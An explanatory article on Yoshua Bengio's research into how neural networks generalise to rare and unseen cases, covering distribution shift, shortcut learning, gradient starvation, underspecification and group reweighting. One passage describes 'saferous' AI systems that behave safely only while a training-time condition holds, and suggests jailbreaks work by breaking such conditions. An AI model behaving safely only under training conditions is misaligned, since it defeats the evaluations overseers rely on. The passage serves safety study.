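# Yoshua Bengio's work on how neural networks generalise to rare and unfamiliar cases

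## What does it mean to generalise outside the training distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a trained model to answer correctly on cases unlike the ones it learned from. Neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most of today's artificial intelligence, have often failed at this. A network can score almost perfectly on one set of photographs and badly on another that people find no harder. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), has worked on this problem since the 2010s. He has drawn on the psychology of deliberate thought and the mathematics of cause and effect to look for solutions. Since 2025 he has also pursued Scientist AI, a design for a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. The problem arises from ordinary statistics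 and from the way engineers train and test networks.

### Training, testing and the one-distribution assumption

Take a network that has to tell cats from dogs. Engineers collect n photographs, each with its correct label. Write x for a photograph, y for its label and f for the function that the network computes. The behaviour of f depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function l measures how bad the answer f(x) is when the true label is y; in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training changes the parameters step by step so as to lower the average loss over the examples:

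training error = (1/n) × ( l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) )

A low training error does not by itself show that a model will generalise. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with two students, one who memorises the answers to old exams and one who learns the patterns in them. If the exam reuses old questions, the memoriser scores 100% and the pattern-finder 90%. On new questions, the pattern-finder may still score 90% while the memoriser cannot answer. Large networks have enough parameters to memorise even randomly assigned labels, so a network with a perfect training score may do no better than guessing on a new photograph.

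What engineers want to know is the generalisation error, the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source:

R(f; P) = E[ l(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) from P

Here P is the training distribution, the probability distribution that the training examples come from, and E is the average over everything P can produce, weighted by probability. Nobody can calculate this average because nobody knows P, so engineers estimate it. They set aside a random part of the labelled data, called the test set, and measure the average loss on it after training. Because the test examples weren't used in training, this is the standard statistical problem of estimating an average from a random sample.

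The estimate depends on the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Statisticians call such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Randomly splitting a single dataset more or less guarantees that the training and test sets have the same distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that the data the network is later used on will have that distribution too.

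Call the distribution of cases there Q. The error that now matters is R(f; Q), the same formula with Q in place of P, and it can differ greatly from R(f; P) even though f has not changed. Suppose a road-sign classifier errs on 1% of daytime images and 40% of night images, and that 99% of its training distribution is daytime. Its error under P is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 1.4%, and its error on a held-out test set will be close to that. In lorries that do half their driving after dark, the same classifier's error is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 20.5%.

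### Four ways a distribution can change

A joint distribution over inputs x and answers y can be written either as P(x) × P(y given x), drawing the input first, or as P(y) × P(x given y), drawing the answer first. Most of the standard terms for distribution shift depend on which of these factors has changed.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the rule linking input to answer does not. The lorries are one example, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a similar one, a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a network trains on photographs of cats and dogs and must then classify cartoons, where a drawn cat should still be labelled a cat. The same chapter describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for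 a disease of older men. It had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could easily tell the two groups apart by age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease, reaching near-perfect accuracy yet being useless in a clinic. Age and hormone levels would be spurious features, meaning that they predict the answer in training but stop predicting it afterwards.

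Class frequencies can change too. In label shift, P(y) moves while P(x given y) stays put. This is the natural assumption for medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. Say that 80% of flu patients cough and 20% of other patients do. When 5% of the people in a waiting room have flu, a cough means flu about 17% of the time. In an epidemic, with flu at 30%, the same cough means flu about 63% of the time. Flu produces coughs exactly as it did before, yet the best guess from a cough has reversed. (Usage is not uniform. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates label shift with a new class that appears from nowhere, whereas the textbook's correction for label shift works only if every class already occurred in training.)

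Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), the rule relating inputs to labels. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so the right label for a picture of one depends on where the user lives. When psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, a patient with unchanged symptoms can get a different label.

The remaining case, an input with probability zero under the training distribution, fits none of these definitions. For example, a source of images might produce red cubes, red spheres and blue spheres, but never a blue cube. A conditional probability is a ratio with P(x) in the denominator, so it is undefined for a blue cube. The training distribution therefore contains no rule from that input to an answer, and one cannot ask whether the rule has changed. More generally, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026)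 shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the training and test distributions give non-zero probability to different sets of inputs.

This fourth case matters most to Bengio because the parts are familiar even though the whole is new. Handling such cases correctly is called systematic generalisation, a term from linguistics, where speakers work out the meaning of a new sentence from words they know. Goyal and Bengio (2020) use science fiction as an example in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. Readers can follow a story and guess at its ending even when its events could not happen to anyone alive today.

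### Rare cases and unseen cases

A rare case has a low but non-zero probability under the training distribution, while an unseen case has probability zero. The two are easy to confuse because both may be missing from a finite dataset. If a situation occurs on average once in 10,000 examples, a training set of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of missing it. With 100,000 examples, that chance drops to about 1 in 22,000. But as Goyal and Bengio point out, even an infinite amount of data from the same source would not include an unseen case.

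The distinction also determines which corrections are possible. Dive into Deep Learning describes a standard correction for covariate shift that weights each training example by the ratio Q(x)/P(x), so an input three times as common in the new setting as in the old one gets a weight of 3. This correction can't account for inputs where P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not, because the ratio is infinite and there is no training example to weight.

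Bengio tends to mention rare and novel situations together. In his lecture slides *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2021) says that people in "novel or rare situations" call on conscious attention to combine the pieces of knowledge they need. Grouping them makes sense in psychology, since people switch from habit (System 1) to slow, deliberate thought (System 2) in both. But it blurs two statistical problems, because more data from the training distribution can in principle solve the problem of rare situations but not of novel ones.

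Bengio's best-known illustration shows how the line between rare and unseen cases can blur. In an interview in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), he observed that someone who has never had a car accident can still imagine one and use other knowledge to work out the right decisions, "at least in your head". In the terms above, a crash is usually a rare case rather than an unseen one, because crashes do happen on the roads this driver uses, even if none has yet happened to this driver. The example is also powerful because the driver cannot safely wait for the data. Finally, it shows that rarity is relative to a training distribution. A language model trained on web text has seen many descriptions of crashes, so it starts from a quite different place than a careful driver with little experience of them.

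### With no new examples, or with a few

Goyal and Bengio place generalisation on a scale according to how many examples from the new distribution, Q, the learner may use. In zero-shot generalisation, the learner must perform on Q without any examples from it. In k-shot generalisation, it first adapts on k examples from Q. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy is its sample complexity, and measuring this gives a finer comparison than pass or fail. Two networks with identical test scores under P may differ enormously under Q, with one recovering after five examples and the other after five thousand.

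Bengio's favourite example is a situation of which the learner has little or no experience. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), a conversation with the Rutgers researcher Stephen Hanson, he describes a person who has only ever driven in North America and rents a car in London. The laws of physics are the same there, people behave mostly as they do at home, and traffic law is almost the same except that one drives on the left. A driver who followed habit would crash. So the driver keeps the changed rule in mind, checks each impulse against it and, with some effort, completes the trip without any practice.

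By the classification above, this is mostly concept shift, since the same stretch of road now requires a different action. However, only one rule has changed. The driver had no examples of London traffic but did have the instruction "drive on the left", which carries a lot of information. Goyal and Bengio stress that a person can apply a new rule after hearing it once, without practice, though awkwardly and slowly at first.

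In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, Hanson objected that people are not very good at this kind of generalisation. Bengio answered that they are better than machines, and Hanson agreed that machines did not do it at all. Bengio's argument requires only that people do it better than networks, which is a much weaker claim than that people do it well.

### What can replace the assumption

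Dive into Deep Learning shows that if the distribution can change in any way, learning a reliable classifier for the new one is impossible. In its example, every cat is now labelled a dog and every dog a cat, while the photographs stay the same. If P is the old distribution and Q the new one, then Q(x) = P(x), but Q(y given x) = 1 − P(y given x). A classifier that was always right is now always wrong, and no algorithm could detect the change from the photographs alone, because they are the same as before.

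Goyal and Bengio's central premise is that we can't draw conclusions about how a model will perform on a new distribution without assuming something about how it relates to the training distribution. Learning theory assumes that test cases come from the training distribution. Without that assumption, they write, "we cannot say anything about generalization to a modified distribution". The premise does not imply that every network will fail. Many models still perform well when the distribution changes, but neither the training error nor the test score gives a reason to expect it.

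A plausible assumption about how two distributions are related may not be enough for a network to generalise from one to the other. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews impossibility results for learning on one distribution to predict on another. Three conditions seem helpful: the rule from input to answer is the same in both distributions; the inputs from the two are hard to tell apart, by a measure that depends on the family of functions the learner may choose from; and some single function in that family has low error on both. The second and third are necessary, and the first cannot replace either of them. So the fact that a cartoon cat is still a cat is not enough, on its own, for a network trained on photographs to generalise to cartoons.

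None of this is special to Bengio, and few statisticians would dispute it. Even within one distribution, a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does best on every possible problem. Bengio's distinctive proposal concerns which assumption to make about mechanisms, the rules by which direct causes each produce an effect. In the 2021 slides he proposes that distributions change because something has intervened on a few causes or mechanisms, while the rest stay as they were. London is a clear example of such a change. Goyal and Bengio also contrast E = mc², which should hold whatever else happens in the world, with "GDP grows by 5% a year", which may fit one country's records well but fail as soon as the economy changes.

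The claim that only a few mechanisms change at a time can be false. For example, a hospital that replaces its scanners, changes its referral policy and starts to serve a different population has changed many mechanisms in one year. Even where the claim is true, a network has to find the right mechanisms in raw pixels or text before it can benefit from their stability.

Bengio has been trying to make that work for about a decade. In 2017 he proposed the consciousness prior, the assumption that a conscious thought involves only a few abstract variables at a time. He presented it to a wide audience on 11 December 2019 in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019). The paper with Goyal followed in 2020, and a revised version in 2022. From 2021 he and his colleagues developed GFlowNets, networks that learn to sample many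 candidate explanations in proportion to how well each one scores. In June 2025 he launched the nonprofit LawZero (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*), and the same year he and his colleagues published the Scientist AI design. A formal argument for its safety came out in July 2026, announced in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the paper that makes this argument, still describes a single fast pass through a neural network as potentially "brittle out of distribution".

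## Why does standard training fail on rare and unfamiliar cases?

A network can reach a low average loss on its training distribution and still be badly wrong on cases that were rare in or missing from its training data. This has four main causes: the average loss gives rare cases little weight, spurious features often predict the training answers well, a feature learned early can keep the network from learning others, and many different functions fit the same data. Each can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

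### Rare cases barely move the average

Suppose 10 of 10,000 training images show a rare situation, such as a person lying in the road. A model that gets all ten wrong and everything else right has an accuracy of 99.9%. Since the training error gives every image equal weight, fixing those ten errors improves accuracy no more than fixing ten errors on blurred pictures of parked cars. Testing doesn't help much either, since a random test set of 1,000 images contains only one such case on average, and often none.

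Large networks complicate this account, because they can fit every training example, including those ten. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked whether they need to. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, which statisticians call a long tail. In any training set, some subpopulations will therefore appear exactly once, and the other examples may give the learner no way to work out the right label for that one. Its only option is to memorise it. Feldman measures memorisation by removing the example and training again:

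memorisation of example i = Pr(correct on i, trained with i) − Pr(correct on i, trained without i)

If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.85, and Feldman would count the label as memorised.

Memorising the example helps with similar cases later if its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the distribution, but the label is almost useless if the subpopulation is far rarer. A learner that has seen only one example can't tell which case applies, so to get close to the lowest possible error it has to memorise all such examples, even some with wrong labels. Feldman calculates how much error increases without this memorisation for 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 samples, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points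 above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

Some evidence for this comes from differential privacy, a family of training methods that prevent memorisation by limiting how much any one example can affect the result. Feldman reports that models trained privately on photographs of house numbers reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. The noise these methods add may account for part of that gap. The theory also assumes that getting one member of a subpopulation right helps with its other members. Feldman gives reasons to expect this of deep networks but does not prove it, and according to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far proofs of this kind apply to more typical datasets.

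Feldman's argument covers rare cases within the training distribution and doesn't directly address unseen cases. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model with new combinations of their features. Giving rare examples more weight is the obvious response to the averaging problem, but it only helps if what the network learns from them also applies to new cases of the same kind.

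### Shortcuts

Most photographs of cows show them standing on grass, so a network that detects grass will do well on a cow-recognition test without having learned much about cows. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" to mean a decision rule that works on a standard test but fails when conditions change. They describe networks that misclassify a cow on a beach and label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

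Geirhos and colleagues also built a small example in which the shortcut is easy to see. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fit the training images perfectly: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People choose shape without thinking, but nothing in the images favours that rule over the others. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in an image, could not have used the position rule. It could still have counted white pixels.

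A held-out test set reveals memorisation but not reliance on a shortcut, such as using grass to recognise cows, because a random split of the same photographs puts cows on grass in the test set too. Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, but the experimenters found that they were using the smell of the paint.

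In some cases a shortcut is the best strategy under the training distribution. One network learned to detect pneumonia from X-rays taken at several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. If 30% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 5% at another, a model that ignores the hospital loses useful information. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the picture. More data from the same clinics wouldn't fix this, because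 ink would predict cancer in that data too.

In the cow photographs, by contrast, the whole animal is usually in view, so a network that recognised cows by their shape would score at least as well in training as one that relied on grass. A conflict between training accuracy and the desired behaviour therefore can't explain why a network would rely on grass instead.

### How one feature starves another

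Bengio has worked on this question himself. Pezeshki, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace the problem to the loss function that most classifiers use. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for anything else, and let the network produce a score s whose sign is its answer. The margin m = y × s is positive when the answer is right, and large when the network is also confident. The logistic loss is

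l = log(1 + e^(−m))

Now take the simplest model with two features, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures grass and x₂ measures the shape of a cow. Training by gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. By the chain rule, the change that one example makes to w₂ is proportional to

y × x₂ × 1/(1 + e^m)

The last factor also appears in the formula for w₁, and it depends only on the total margin m, regardless of which feature produced it. At the start, m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Grass is easy to detect, so w₁ grows quickly. Suppose this growth alone raises m to 5. The factor is then 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067, roughly 75 times smaller than at the start. From then on, this example hardly changes w₂, even though the network has learned almost nothing about the shape of a cow.

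The factor never reaches zero, but training for longer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer didn't bring back the curved boundary, and neither did a different optimiser or several standard methods for reducing overfitting.

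They also prove that, for two coupled features of unequal strength, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers a two-class problem and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters. This is a considerable simplification, but the experiments go beyond it.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the result with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero training loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it makes no errors from which it could learn chess, even though the book contains the information about how to play. They conclude that learning to follow the arrows is harmful only because the network learns nothing else.

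Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, adding (λ/2) × s² to each example's loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. More confidence still reduces the original loss but increases the penalty, and the two effects balance at a certain margin. With λ = 0.1 this margin is about 1.6, where the factor in the gradient is still about 0.16. If a network relies on grass alone, images full of grass overshoot that margin and images with little grass fall short of it. The network therefore still has errors to correct, and other features can help to correct them. The method doesn't train the network to ignore grass. On a test with coloured digits, networks trained this way learned the misleading colour as well as the shape of the digit.

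For a more realistic test, the researchers trained networks to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Hair colour is correlated with gender in these photographs, and blond men make up 0.85% of the training images (1,387 out of about 162,000).

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group | What it needs besides the images and hair labels |
|---|---|---|---|
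| Standard training | 94.61% | 40.35% | Nothing |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.64% | 83.24% | Tuning of four settings |
| Learning from Failure | Not reported | 81.24% | A second network, trained at the same time |
| Group DRO | 91.76% | 87.78% | Labels for the spurious feature |

Standard training got 60% of blond men wrong, which is worse than random guessing. If blond men are about as rare in the test set as in the training set, those errors lower overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Spectral decoupling doubled accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 3 points.

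However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of decoupling. The researchers used a variant in which they tuned the penalty strength and a target score separately for blond and dark hair, and separate targets alone could shift the network's answers towards "blond". Starvation isn't always harmful. If new cases resemble the training examples, a network that ignores weak features is less likely to overfit, and Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why large networks generalise as well as they do.

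### Many functions fit the same data

Even if a network used every informative feature, its training examples would still leave open what it should do elsewhere. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show this by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner sees the correct output for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k outputs, so k^(n−m) functions agree with everything the learner has seen. For any unseen input, each possible output is given by exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions, an equal share of 1/k.

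In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). Nearly everyone would say 0. But the function that gives the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also matches all three examples, and its value at 0 is 9. About 288 quintillion functions match the examples, and they split evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0).

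This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem counts all functions equally, but nobody thinks they are all equally likely in the real world, so it doesn't imply that learning will fail in practice. Successful learning does need an inductive bias, though, and a learner can't get its first one from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when a learner uses the many problems it has already solved to infer what the next one will be like.

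Ebtekar and colleagues disagree with Bengio about which preference, or inductive bias, to build into a learner. Goyal and Bengio call inductive biases "training data in disguise", because a good one can replace many examples, and they look for useful ones in human conscious thought. Ebtekar and colleagues favour a much more general bias, towards whatever a short program can compute given all the information the learner already has. They quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that building in our ideas of how we think has not worked in the long run. If Sutton is right, that is a problem for Bengio's approach. However, no computer can carry out Ebtekar and colleagues' alternative exactly.

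When a classifier identifies water birds by the water behind them, one way to decide whether the algorithm is the problem is to ask if an ideal predictor with the same information would also rely on the water. If it would, a better algorithm won't help, and engineers need to add data or assumptions. If it wouldn't, the algorithm is the problem. Nobody can run the ideal predictor, so this comparison helps frame the question but can't yet be used as a test.

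The theorem covers all conceivable functions, most of which no network would ever learn. D'Amour and colleagues studied the functions that ordinary training produces. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, and they tested whether such models also behave alike on other kinds of data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy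 on corrupted ones.

A larger model that had first trained on a much bigger image collection did better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated images with a spread of 0.8 points. But on images with altered contrast, its spread was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

This experiment distinguishes underspecification from a structural failure like the ink marks. If the training data force every good model to use a bad feature, all 50 copies should fail in the same way, so different degrees of failure suggest that chance determined how much each copy relied on the feature. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. They tested ten versions, again differing only in their random starting values, on images from a type of camera not used in training. Accuracy varied more between versions on these images than on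 the standard test set. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

Underspecification can occur without a neural network or a change in the underlying rules. D'Amour and colleagues also fitted a textbook model of an epidemic to its first few weeks. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 a day. The two curves look the same at first, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. More data from the early weeks, however precise,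 would not distinguish the two cases without an outside fact, such as a clinical estimate of how long patients remain infectious.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same logic to the safety of AI systems. They adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once the system is in use. Every safe answer in the training data is also a saferous answer, so the same training could produce a system that is safe in general or one that is safe only while E holds. They suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model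 to break its own rules, work by creating a situation in which some such condition no longer holds. Good behaviour in training therefore cannot rule out a saferous system, though the example gives no estimate of how likely one is. A system could be saferous without deception or any hidden aim, just as a network can go by position instead of shape.

### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

A model's accuracy on test data from its training distribution is often a very good guide to its accuracy on data from a different one. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and measured each model's accuracy on both kinds of data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, with the axes rescaled, the models fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected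 set of similar photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on later years and scored on the region of the world where they did worst, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the number of training examples moved it along the same line.

The models still lost accuracy, often a lot, when the distribution changed. But the line shows that models with better ordinary accuracy also did better on the shifted data, by a predictable amount. If those models had been ahead because of shortcuts that broke under the shift, their lead should have shrunk or reversed. On these datasets, then, harmful shortcuts seem to have mattered less than the cow example would suggest, and making models more accurate also made them more robust. Miller and colleagues leave open whether that is the best way to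 improve robustness.

They also found exceptions. On tissue slides from breast-cancer patients, models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored between about 50%, no better than chance, and 95% at a new hospital. Training first on ImageNet did not make the models more predictable. On wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models that had trained on ImageNet first, but only 54% among those trained from scratch.

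The line is compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy differed widely, so the trend was larger than the scatter around it. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues compared all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so the differences between them were mostly scatter. An engineer can therefore rely on the line when choosing between an old model and a much better new one, but it is of little help in choosing between two equally accurate models.

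Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models with better ordinary accuracy can do worse on shifted data, which reverses the usual relationship. This can happen when the training data contains wrong labels and irrelevant features that the model can use to fit them. The finding qualifies Feldman's argument, because memorising some wrong labels may reduce errors on the training distribution but increase them elsewhere.

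In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks show the line because their shifts don't reverse or remove any misleading correlation. If the cows in the shifted photographs are still standing on grass, the test doesn't measure whether a model relies on grass. On this view, the line is partly a result of which datasets researchers chose to test on.

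Even where models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on shifted data, this relationship describes averages. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which it breaks down. Such a search will nearly always find some, so the result matters mainly because the examples in these groups shared recognisable content. The researchers also studied chest X-rays from two hospitals, where models that did well at the first also appeared to do well at the second. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at the second.

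## Can more data, or reweighted data, fix rare cases?

Collecting more data helps with rare cases, but slowly. If a situation appears once in 10,000 images, a team that wants 1,000 examples of it needs about 10 million images, nearly all of them showing things the network already handles. Giving more weight in training to the rare examples already in the dataset is usually cheaper.

### Making a few examples count for more

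Engineers can do this by resampling, which means showing the network the rare examples more often. Or they can leave the sampling alone and multiply each example's loss by a weight. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and the Q(x)/P(x) correction for covariate shift is an example of it. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, set out why that correction should work. The training examples come from P, so the P(x) cancels and leaves the average loss under the new distribution Q:

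E under P of [ (Q(x)/P(x)) × loss ] = sum over x of P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x)) × loss(x) = E under Q of [ loss ]

The weighted average is right on average, but it can be very noisy. Take the dataset with 10 rare images in 10,000 and give the rare ones half of the total weight. Each rare image then carries 5% of the total, as much as 999 ordinary images. The usual measure of what this costs is the effective sample size:

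(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the ten rare images contribute 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 to the sum of squared weights, and the other 9,990 images together contribute only about 0.000025. The effective sample size is the reciprocal of that sum, 1/0.025025, or about 40. If losses vary equally in both groups, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over 40 images, and its standard error is about 16 times that of the unweighted average over all 10,000. Reweighting also gives the network no new poses or streets beyond those in its ten pictures of a person lying in the road.

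As with unseen cases, reweighting cannot help with a rare case that the sample happened to miss, because there is no example to reweight.

### Training for the worst group

Importance weighting requires a guess about Q. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the guess with a list of known groups and trains for whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

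minimise over f: the maximum over groups g of (average loss of f on group g)

If a classifier's average losses on four groups are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, only the 1.5 counts. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and scales the network's updates by these weights. It raises a group's weight when the group's loss is high, whether or not the group is rare. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the worst one. A low worst-group loss on the underlying distribution therefore protects against any change in how common the groups are.

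To test the method, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against land.

Group DRO's first results were disappointing. On one dataset, standard training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, and group DRO raised the worst-group score to 76.9%. On the celebrity hair-colour photographs it made no difference, with both methods scoring 41.1% on the worst group. The networks had fitted nearly every training image, including the rare ones. When the training loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has little loss left to reduce, and the errors appear only on new images.

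Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting everything, either by ending training early or by greatly increasing the penalty on large parameters (on Waterbirds, to 10,000 times its usual strength). The networks then had to make some mistakes, and the training objective determined which groups those mistakes fell in. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 21.3% with standard training and 84.6% with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues improved the group DRO result further by adding a term proportional to 1/√n to the loss of each group of size n, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing.

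They then tuned each method separately and compared them on three tasks. In the third, MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious feature in this task because they often appear in contradictions.

| Task | Standard training: worst group / average | Upweighting rare groups: worst group / average | Group DRO: worst group / average |
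|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% / 97.0% | 88.0% / 95.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% / 94.9% | 83.3% / 92.9% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% / 82.8% | 64.8% / 81.2% | 77.7% / 81.4% |

On the two image tasks, most of the gain came from sampling every group equally often. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did not help the worst group, apparently because training overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Better weights might not have solved this. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but neural networks have non-convex losses, for which such a set may not exist.

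Group DRO requires someone to notice that backgrounds matter and to label the background in every training image. Sagawa and colleagues report that it still helps when the groups are imperfectly specified. But its guarantee covers only new mixtures of the training groups, not new groups such as waterbirds in car parks.

### Why the weights can wear off

Byrd and Lipton had already found that importance weighting can lose its effect as training goes on. Weights matter when a model is too simple to fit its data. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights help determine where. A network that can get every training example right doesn't face that trade-off.

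The logistic loss shows what happens instead. When the margin m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), so multiplying it by a weight c gives

c × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln c))

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. But once a network has separated its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. This makes the margins grow, so a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the boundary in linear networks settles according to where the training examples lie, regardless of their weights.

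Byrd and Lipton tested whether this also happens in ordinary networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weightings ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weighting changed the predictions a good deal. After 1,000 passes through the data, it had no clear relationship to the share of test images the networks labelled as dogs. Leaving out some of one class's images had a lasting effect, since it changed which examples the networks had to fit.

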